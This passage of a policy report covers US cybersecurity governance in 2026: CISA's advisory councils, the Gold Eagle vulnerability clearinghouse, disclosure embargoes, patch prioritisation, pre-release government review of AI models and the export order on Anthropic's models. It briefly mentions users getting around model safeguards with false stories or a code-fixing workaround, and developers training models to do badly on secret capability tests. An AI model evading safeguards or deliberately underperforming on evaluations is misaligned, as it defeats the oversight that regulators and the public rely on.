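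Companies also lost a legal protection in March 2025, when DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, under which companies and agencies had met since 2006. American law requires many government advisory groups to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish records. The council was exempt, so a power company could describe a weakness in its network without revealing it to the public or to foreign spies. The 2015 Sharing Act protects the records that companies exchange, but it does not exempt their joint advice to the government from these requirements.

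CISA announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, around the start of July 2026, about 16 months later. It has four types of council and an initial term of two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). ANCHOR-CI restores a formal place to meet, though companies that stopped attending in 2025 may take longer to return.

Industry has tried to fill part of the gap. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Companies can write such plans without CISA but cannot order agencies to help.

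CISA also had no visible part in the White House's newest AI project, the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and critical infrastructure, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, experts warned that CISA's absence could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators (Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The agency still helps run Gold Eagle, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

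### The proposed AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. DHS would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan set no budget, deadline or membership rules. By November 2026, there was no clear public sign that the center had opened.

The proposal also leaves "AI security threats" undefined. The term could mean attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, or attacks that people carry out with AI. A hospital needs to know about both, but different people hold the evidence. A company that uses a chatbot may be the first to notice someone tampering with it, while only the developer can see an attacker's instructions to the model.

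Developers could give the older bodies that view of the attacker, which Anthropic had in the GTG-1002 case. They could also report stolen keys to their models, the tasks attackers are handing over to AI, and the false stories that get around safeguards. An ISAC could turn this into warnings for each sector, such as telling hospitals, before anyone broke in, that somebody had been asking a model to search for a particular file-transfer program.

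Daniel told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably stretch to much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms for threats such as distillation attacks. In these attacks, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. He suggests renewing the Act unchanged for a few years while Congress works out the new terms. This seems sensible, because a rushed definition could protect too little or let companies share far more about their customers than they need to.

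AI developers, like hospitals, might also prefer reading a new center's threat intelligence to contributing their own, and the Act would stop a government-run center from penalizing them for it. A proposal to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency, would give AI companies access to federal services and tools (CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026)). A smaller CISA might struggle to take on another sector.

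### Sharing among developers and the British secondments

AI developers already share some information without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and flaws in their models and safeguards.

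Such sharing helps against attackers who split their work between models. One developer might see someone survey a network, and another might see the same person ask for an exploit. Each request could look harmless alone. If the developers compared server addresses or payment details, they could recognize that both accounts belong to the same attacker and ban them.

Antitrust law complicates cooperation between developers. The Act lets two developers exchange indicators and help each other against an attack, but it expressly does not permit boycotts. Developers are therefore safer deciding individually whether to ban a customer than agreeing on a joint blacklist. The forum is also small and does not include hospitals or most makers of open-weight models. Little is public about what its members exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether it works better than AIS.

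Britain's NCSC puts less emphasis on records and more on people. Under its Industry 100 program, which began in 2017, companies send employees to work at the center part-time, often one day a week, and continue to pay their salaries. These employees pass security vetting and can discuss secret evidence with the center's staff.

A hospital engineer on secondment could explain on the spot why a proposed fix would shut down a scanner. AIS cannot do that, and a written warning often leaves such questions unanswered. But a secondment takes a skilled person away from work every week, which is harder for the invented hospital, with its small security team, than for a large bank. The engineer also could not share everything they learned with the hospital, because some of it would be secret. Secondments are better for deciding what a warning should contain than for delivering it to thousands of organizations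 within hours.

### The privacy objection

Critics have long objected that a law for sharing threat data could become a way to pass personal information to the government. The Act has safeguards against this. Before sharing data, a company must remove any irrelevant personal information it recognizes. Federal agencies must limit how long they keep what remains, and officials who deliberately break the rules face sanctions. A company may also decline to share anything.

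The Act's privacy protections have limits. A company must remove only what it knows to be personal, so it need not investigate every doubtful case. It may leave in personal information that directly relates to the threat, such as the email address of an employee whose account the intruders took over. That employee cannot sue over the sharing if the company followed the Act. The exemption from freedom-of-information requests reassures companies, but it also makes it harder for the employee to find out about the sharing.

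The government may also use the data for purposes other than cybersecurity, including preventing deaths or serious economic harm, protecting children, and prosecuting identity fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. Many people would accept some of these uses, but the added uses make the data more valuable to investigators. The Act also requires DHS to pass records automatically to other agencies, including the Defense Department, so routing everything through DHS does not keep the data from the military.

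The inspector general's 2025 review found no known harm. CISA officials reported no privacy violations, no complaints that a company had failed to remove personal information, and no adverse effects on Americans. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding rests largely on the agency's own answers, and people who do not know their data was shared cannot complain.

AI developers' data would put much more strain on the safeguards than server addresses do, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families. In the case of the French-speaking activist, sharing the full logs for the stolen keys would also have exposed the keys' rightful owners. A developer could instead share the attacker's server addresses and a short description of the method. When Congress updates the Act's definitions, it could require this narrower sharing and allow developers to hand over full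 conversations only with a warrant or in an emergency.

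## Gold Eagle: a government clearinghouse for software flaws

Maintainers of open-source software now receive reports of flaws faster than they can check and fix them, because AI has made flaws easier to find. In six hours with Anthropic's Mythos, the software security company Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws in a single open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of these flaws let an outsider run code on a machine without logging in. Someone, often a volunteer, still has to understand each flaw, fix it and make sure the fix breaks nothing. In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to collect and sort these reports and help get the flaws fixed.

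### Too many reports for volunteers

Small open-source projects mostly depend on somebody enjoying the work. In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, maintainer Russ Allbery (2026) argues that AI-driven security reports make the work less enjoyable. He thinks volunteers handle urgent reports mostly out of obligation, and he wonders when the added pressure will make them quit. Money would help only some of them, because many have full-time jobs and no time for more paid work, and almost nobody offers them enough to leave those jobs. He expects that shaming volunteers would work at first, but that they would then start avoiding the project.

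Allbery's problem includes reports of real flaws, which take the most work, so a better filter for false reports would not solve it. Jeremy Stanley, another maintainer whom Allbery quotes, wants more people to take over dull everyday tasks so that those who know the code have time for security.

False reports are a burden too. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, recalls that the makers of curl, a widely used file transfer tool, had to cancel their bug bounty because of worthless AI-generated submissions, and adds that many projects now discard such reports without answering. By October, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing real flaws found by AI. He argued in Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* that these flaws tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use. If he is right, many of them can wait,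 but maintainers have to read the reports to know which ones.

### Shorter embargoes

Some projects have responded by shortening the period of secrecy. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after August 1, 2026. Its maintainers had noticed that people who fix a flaw during the embargo mostly do so in the first 30 days. GNOME's security team will also stop forwarding reports to projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contain some, according to the announcement quoted by Obenour (2026) on the same mailing list. The man who had handled this work for six years was stepping down in November and looking for a successor.

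Stanley was tempted to go further and give up embargoes for anything a researcher finds with a language model. Bachmeyer explains that if one person finds a flaw by running a tool, another can find it with the same tool. If the second person is a criminal, the embargo has only delayed the fix, because fewer people can work on a flaw while it is secret.

The value of embargoes and of removing duplicate reports depends on how often two searches find the same flaw. People in the field disagree about this, and nobody has published data good enough to settle it. Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* reports that findings "barely overlap", although they cluster in the same few dozen widely used libraries. If so, embargoes still protect people, and a clearinghouse would save little work by removing duplicates. If overlap is common, removing duplicates is valuable, but keeping flaws secret delays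 attackers less.

A case from October 2026 supports Bachmeyer. Two groups independently used AI to find the same two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation warned users on October 21, about 18 hours before it expected to release a patch. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, somebody accidentally released a video of the attack more than 12 hours before the patch was due, and others used AI to work out the flaw from it. A security company then published its own fix six hours early. Several European governments took websites offline.

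Sundararajan recounts in *Black October* that volunteers did much of the patching and that the first patch did not cover older versions of PHP. Cloudflare's chief executive claimed that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. A warning without a patch helped anyone able to switch a site off, but it also showed attackers where to look. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now build working exploits from such public clues, and that projects therefore need to release patches faster.

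### The order and the agencies

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, which also covers government review of AI models before release. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave Treasury 30 days to form a body that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily. The body would find and confirm flaws, help rank repairs and distribute patches, and coordinate searches so that participants don't all scan the same code.

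The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it was already receiving reports. The clearinghouse was to use "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it got no new money. Officials would not name the companies involved, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, though Anthropic has said it would take part.

| Body | Publicly described role | Still unclear |
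|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads and houses the clearinghouse | Who runs it from day to day |
| CISA | Helps run it and manages the disclosure of flaws | Whether it has enough staff |
| Pentagon | Supports it; Treasury consults the NSA's director | Which reports its staff can see, and when |
| CERT/CC | Receives ranked reports for possible disclosure | How its role changed after September |

Treasury is an unusual choice to lead a program about software. One reason for the choice is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, as Cybersecurity Dive notes. On launch day the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data or fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA partly answered the second question a month later,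 in August, when it said that Gold Eagle screens incoming reports and adds to private work on flaws without replacing it, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

### The route of one report

Suppose the unchecked name length in the medical-scan example is in a free software library maintained by one volunteer. Two scanner manufacturers and the vendor of the hospital's file-transfer program have built the library into their products. In October 2026, a researcher finds the flaw with an AI model and decides to tell the government as well as the volunteer.

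Anyone can submit a report. Until September the researcher would have used VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a web platform that CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon ran with CISA's sponsorship. She could have stayed anonymous, but under CERT/CC's older rules she would then have been excluded from the discussion of her own case. On September 17 CISA replaced the platform with VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Gold Eagle's intake probably moved too, since CISA built Gold Eagle to work with the old platform.

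The next step is validation. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that an AI front end would help sort submissions and pick out those that need a closer look. No official has explained how it distinguishes real flaws from invented ones. For this flaw, it could open the malicious file to see whether the program crashes, as the systems in DARPA's contest did. The open administrator page in the hospital's program would be harder to check because nothing crashes, and the checker needs information about who was supposed to see the page. Bachmeyer objects to AI filters in general because a flaw stays unfixed if the filter wrongly rejects the report. He also says the same model might generate a bogus report and then check it, and he doubts that a model can recognize its own inventions.

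The system then looks for duplicate reports. In *Insights into the CVD Process*, Bean (2026), whose team at Idaho National Laboratory handles disclosures for CISA, describes the existing manual procedure, which checks each report against published CVEs, old cases and earlier publications. Gold Eagle presumably automates this and also compares reports that are still secret. Three researchers might send three different files that all trigger the name-length flaw, and software could match them by the line of code that fails. A careless match could close a report of a separate flaw as a duplicate.

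If the report qualifies, CERT/CC opens a case. An analyst puts the researcher in touch with the volunteer and can bring in the scanner manufacturers and the file-transfer vendor. CERT/CC publishes the flaw after 45 days or another agreed period, and it can do so even if a vendor never replies.

Gold Eagle's method for ranking cases is not public. A White House official told reporters in July that engineers from government and industry would "triage, prioritize, and fix" flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CISA's August description covers only taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates, so it is unclear how much repair work those engineers do. The administrators were still building a way to share information about flaws with participants without leaking it.

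Even if a Gold Eagle engineer writes a perfect patch for the library, the volunteer has to accept it, the vendor and both manufacturers have to build it into their products, and the hospital has to install the updates. Gold Eagle cannot order any of them to act.

There are still no public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates or how many flaws it has helped to fix. Its role, if any, in the PHP emergency is also unclear. The newest official statement came from Gazlay on October 28. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* paraphrased him as saying that the platform was "preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases". The White House had announced more than three months earlier that Gold Eagle was already at work.

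### Stamos, Moussouris and Lorenc

Security specialists disagree about whether the government should be doing this. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, an AI coding security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no need for the government to step in here." He thinks companies are doing the job well, and that Congress gave CISA the task of warning the public about flaws when an official body is needed. He would rehire the agency's staff and rebuild its relationships with industry. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, which had already shrunk the agency, proposed last spring to cut its programs by $700 million.

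His second point is stronger than his first. Private coordination went badly with the PHP flaws. Companies and researchers found them, but also leaked them and published a fix too early. A clearinghouse might not have prevented this either, because it could not have stopped an accidental video. But rebuilding CISA would help with warnings, repairs and much else, while a Treasury program starts without the trust researchers place in CISA and CERT/CC.

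Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, sees more value in the idea. She wants someone to confirm reports and merge duplicates before they reach maintainers, then send the fix to everyone affected. But Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own participants, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like. She would therefore first stop government agencies from duplicating each other's searches.

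She doubts that CERT/CC has the money for enough analysts, and reports could wait weeks or months. As a hypothetical example, if 200,000 reports arrived in a year and software discarded 95 percent, analysts would still have 10,000 to examine. If each analyst finished 200 a year, the center would need 50 analysts. A filter that discarded 99 percent would cut that number to 10, but if 1 percent of the reports were serious, the filter would have to keep exactly those reports to avoid missing any.

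Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks the worry about validation is "probably a bit outdated" because organizations have learned to separate real flaws from nonsense. He sees a role for the government later in the process, telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, and a power company that cannot patch an old controller may need advice on protecting it another way. Providing such warnings and advice is probably the best use of a small program, since private companies already find and confirm many flaws but lack access to government intelligence.

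All three have a commercial interest in the subject. Lorenc's company runs a rival clearinghouse, Moussouris sells advice on disclosure programs, and Stamos works for a firm that sells security for AI-written code. Others with no obvious product to sell share some of their doubts. Noah Ringler, who once led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government didn't put more resources into the existing systems.

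### One store of unpatched flaws

A database of unfixed software flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" Moussouris asks in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*.

Chainguard answers that the danger depends on how long each flaw stays in the store. The average number of flaws in the store equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays. If 1,000 flaws arrive each month and each takes 90 days to fix, a thief could steal about 3,000 at any moment. If each takes two days, a thief could steal about 67. A large clearinghouse that works fast could therefore expose fewer flaws than a small, slow one.

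The arithmetic is right, but it helps Chainguard more than Gold Eagle. Chainguard builds patched versions of open-source software itself and says it handles most published flaws in about two days. Gold Eagle has to wait for volunteers and vendors, whose speed it doesn't control. It could still reduce the damage by storing only that a flaw exists and leaving the working exploit with the vendor, but its analysts would then find it harder to confirm reports or match duplicates.

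Companies also worry about the consequences of reporting flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting a flaw. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* and wanted clearer protection for firms that report a flaw before it has a fix. Officials rely on the 2015 Sharing Act for this protection, but the Act favors the Homeland Security channel, so a bank's lawyer would want to know whether a report to a Treasury-led clearinghouse qualifies.

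### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

Three industry projects appeared within about a month of Gold Eagle's launch, and they overlap with it in different places.

| Project | Run by | Main work | Known supporters or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinates disclosure for open-source projects | Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies |
| Athena | Chainguard | Collects secret flaws and builds patched versions | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase; over 2,000 patches by its own count |
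| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes | No public count of fixes |
| Gold Eagle | US government | Screens reports and coordinates disclosure and repair | No public list of members or count of fixes |

Athena has the most published numbers, all from Chainguard. By the summer, it had taken in more than 20,000 findings and shipped more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, or about ten findings for every patch. That ratio is not a repair rate, because one patch may cover several findings and some findings may be false or already fixed. But it suggests that the pool of findings was growing, and Chainguard wrote that "if our pool is growing, we're failing".

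Chainguard also admits that patching a library in its own collection is easier than getting the original fixed. Until the volunteer who maintains the original accepts the change, everyone who downloads it from there gets the flaw. The company promised to publish its median repair time and the share of patches that reach the original projects. Those figures would be a far better measure of Athena than the number of findings.

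Akrites was due to start work in September, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). Its approach worries some of the people it is meant to help. Allbery reads it as a threat to take important projects away from volunteers who can't keep up and give them to paid staff. He concedes that this may be more reliable, since nobody relies on volunteers to maintain other critical infrastructure, but he doubts that the volunteers would keep working on the projects afterwards. Obenour is more sympathetic to the companies, which want somebody to guarantee a fix by a certain date. A lone maintainer can't guarantee that even if well paid, because one person has to sleep and take holidays.

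Having four clearinghouses also creates work. If a company reports the name-length flaw to Athena and a researcher reports it to Gold Eagle, the two clearinghouses need to agree on a publication date, or one will publish while the other is still preparing a patch. Four clearinghouses make six pairs that have to cooperate, and thirty would make 435. Chainguard concludes that a few large clearinghouses should survive. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a single clearinghouse would be a bigger target for theft, and other countries would not want to send secret flaws in their power grids to Washington.

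### Flaws that the government keeps

US agencies also find flaws themselves, and they don't always tell the vendor. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a flaw. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then argue for disclosing it or keeping it secret, and a board settles disagreements. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations against how widely people use the software and how likely an enemy is to find the flaw. It also considers the harm to companies and allies if the secret comes out. If the government keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

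A leak in 2017 showed what can go wrong when a government keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA had found a flaw in Windows file sharing and built an exploit for it, known as EternalBlue, without telling Microsoft. After learning that somebody had stolen its tools, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14, and the WannaCry attack used it on May 12, 59 days after the patch. Much of the damage occurred because computer owners were slow to install the patch, but they would have had years to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw.

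AI weakens the case for keeping such secrets because it makes others more likely to find the same flaws, which also expose American companies. An agency might accept a 5 percent chance each year that someone else will find a flaw if it is valuable for spying. If AI models raise that chance to 5 percent each month, it reaches 46 percent within a year.

Gold Eagle raises a different problem because outsiders bring the flaws to the government. The NSA both spies on foreign computers and defends American ones, and Treasury had to consult the NSA's director when setting up the clearinghouse. The equities process was generally not meant for flaws that researchers hand over for quick disclosure, so those reports probably bypass it. That saves time, but it leaves unclear whether the NSA may exploit a reported flaw abroad while the vendor is still writing the patch. A 45-day embargo followed by weeks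 of slow patching could give NSA operators about three months to use the flaw.

There is no public evidence that the NSA has used clearinghouse reports for attacks. But Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order created no public governance structure or independent oversight for the clearinghouse. A researcher in Berlin therefore has to rely on the government's good faith if she reports a flaw there, and she can report it to the vendor instead. Involving the NSA could also help, since it may know that a hostile group is already using the flaw. A written rule could let NSA analysts add that information but forbid them to use reports for attacks, and an outside inspector could check who opened which file.

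### Which flaws to patch first

CISA can give orders to one group of software users, federal civilian agencies. On June 10, 2026, eight days after Trump's order, it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells them how to decide which flaws to fix first. Agencies had relied heavily on fixed severity scores, but they must now consider four factors, which the table applies to the two invented flaws.

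| Factor | Open administrator page on a file server | Name-length flaw on a scanner workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers reach the machine? | Yes, from the internet | Only from inside the network |
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | Yes | No |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | Yes | Only in part, since someone has to open the file |
| How much control does it give? | Partial | Complete |

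The directive's factors rightly put the file server first, because criminals are already using that flaw and can reach the server from anywhere, whereas a severity score might put the workstation first because the attacker gains more control there.

Moussouris complains that two or three of the four factors depend on the organization, so a central body cannot give a hospital, a bank and a federal agency one correct order. Whether attackers can reach a flaw certainly depends on the organization, since one hospital may have put its file server on the internet and another behind a firewall. But whether criminals have exploited the flaw is the same for everyone, and whether they can automate the attack is mostly the same. Gold Eagle could answer those two questions and leave each organization to answer the rest.

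Gazlay argues for selective patching, saying that most flaws "can be safely ignored". Mosk's finding that attackers soon exploited only about 1 percent of published flaws supports him. But in the same talk, Gazlay described how his own team used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run code. An agency may therefore have to reassess a minor flaw months after deciding to ignore it.

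Patching deadlines can now be very short. On October 13, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, which employees use to reach office networks from home. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that attackers had combined the flaw with two others to take over a fully patched device, and one of the three still had no fix. Agencies that met the deadline also had to check whether attackers had already broken in. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that agencies already miss deadlines for flaws in CISA's catalog, and that coordination doesn't give them more engineers.

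Hurried patching is also risky. In November an internal NSA communications system went down. According to Mother Jones, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the agency had been patching a flaw announced the month before, which researchers had found with heavy help from AI. Three days leave little time for the testing that the invented hospital did before it updated its server. If a machine can't be patched safely that fast, its owner can often disconnect it from the internet and then test the patch, as several European governments did with their PHP sites.

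## Government access to models before release

Agencies with three days to install a patch would have more time if someone had learned what the newest models could do before attackers got them. Executive Order 14409, which created Gold Eagle, also invites developers to show the government their most capable models early, though they may decline. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released.

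### How the review is supposed to work

Most of the order concerns ordinary defense. In the text the White House published, Trump tells agencies to protect military and civilian networks, hire security specialists and look for grant money for AI that finds flaws. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

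Section 3, on the review of models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare, with other agencies, a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A model whose abilities pass a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, among others.

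Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model on March 1. It can ask the government whether the model is covered and, if so, give officials access for up to 30 days, until March 31. The model then goes to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. They might include a power company and the vendor of the invented hospital program. The developer releases the model to the public later, on a date it sets.

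Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although some accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The order does not say how long the partners' head start lasts, or what happens if officials find something alarming near the end of the 30 days. It does bar officials from using the section as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit.

If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the label. But a developer that can't see the threshold also can't predict whether its next model will exceed it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes combining a public screen with secret tests. Earlier American proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training. Developers can easily know in advance how much computation they will use, but further training can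 add dangerous abilities with very little computation, so De Mooy would use this measure only to decide which models need a closer look.

### From 90 days to 30

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government longer access, up to 90 days, and an even earlier draft reportedly would have made the review mandatory. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22.

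It is unclear who pressed for the cut. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* mentions internal disagreements over the timing of some provisions but doesn't name who was involved. AI companies had an obvious interest in a shorter wait, and officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans that spring, but neither fact shows that the companies asked for the change or brought it about.

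The length of a government review matters to defenders as well as to companies. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to its partners on April 7, 111 days before the date set for the release of Kimi K3's weights. If the partners had first waited 30 days for a review, their head start would have shrunk to 81 days, and a 90-day wait would have reduced it to 21. The order permits a developer to show officials an unfinished model while its own tests are still running, which can avoid most of this loss.

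### A framework that stayed secret

The framework was due on August 1. Two days later, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cited an official who said the administration had finalized it. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and seems to have remained so.

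The government has not named the developers that take part either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with officials on releases. On June 26, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It had shown officials the model beforehand and told them who the partners were. Sobhan (2026) confirms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the request concerned GPT-5.6, and De Mooy writes that the restricted phase lasted two weeks. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step" while it and the administration developed a repeatable process. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

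### The export order of June 12

OpenAI had seen how the government could treat a company it considered uncooperative. Two weeks earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its public version with safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
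| June 12 | Commerce imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic switches both models off worldwide |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only |
| June 30 | Commerce ends the controls after 18 days |
| July 1 | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 |

"Any foreign person" included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. If the vendor of the hospital program employed a Canadian engineer in Boston, she would have needed a license to use Fable 5, but her American colleagues would not. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so everyone lost access.

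Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export license for something the rules had not listed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter had applied to every foreigner in the world.

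The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the controls. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, it can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

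Both grounds depend on Commerce's new claim that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model never leaves the data center. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of software as outside its export rules unless technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide rule based on that worry.

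### The disputed reason

Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which could give users access to the underlying model's hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputes how serious this was. It says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. Anthropic argues that recalling models over such weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer.

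If Anthropic's account is accurate, the demonstration was a poor reason to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users. But outsiders can't tell from minor flaws how much more the same method could have unlocked, and the government has published no evidence that would help them judge. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find methods that defeat its safeguards broadly.

A senior administration official also complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough, and that it had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

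S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When members of Congress asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. No other department had reviewed the letter, and he said none had to. Trump's order, signed ten days before the letter, had told the NSA to judge cyber abilities in consultation with several agencies.

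Anthropic got the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lifted by agreeing to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the government on how it releases future ones, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic does not meet these commitments or circumstances change. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out using his order to create a system of approvals, but Commerce had its own powers and did not need the order.

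### What the cutoff meant for allies

Commerce at first made no exception for allies and published no criteria by which an allied government could qualify for one. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Customers usually had no claim under their contracts, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that ordinary continuity plans had not covered the risk. Such plans assume that a supplier has failed and will try to recover, but Anthropic was obeying the law and could not fix the problem.

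A country whose defenders lose access to a strong model while attackers keep one resembles the "organization left behind" in the exposure model. The loss matters most for software that only people in that country check for flaws, such as a national tax system. It matters less for widely used software, because French hospitals, for example, receive Microsoft's patches whether or not France has the model.

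Woodward and Rogoyski say the danger lies in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings that an organization can fix without a frontier model. Eighteen days without Fable 5 probably did little damage to anyone's defenses. A similar cutoff in a few years would do more harm if hospitals and utilities had come to rely on such models to find and repair flaws every day.

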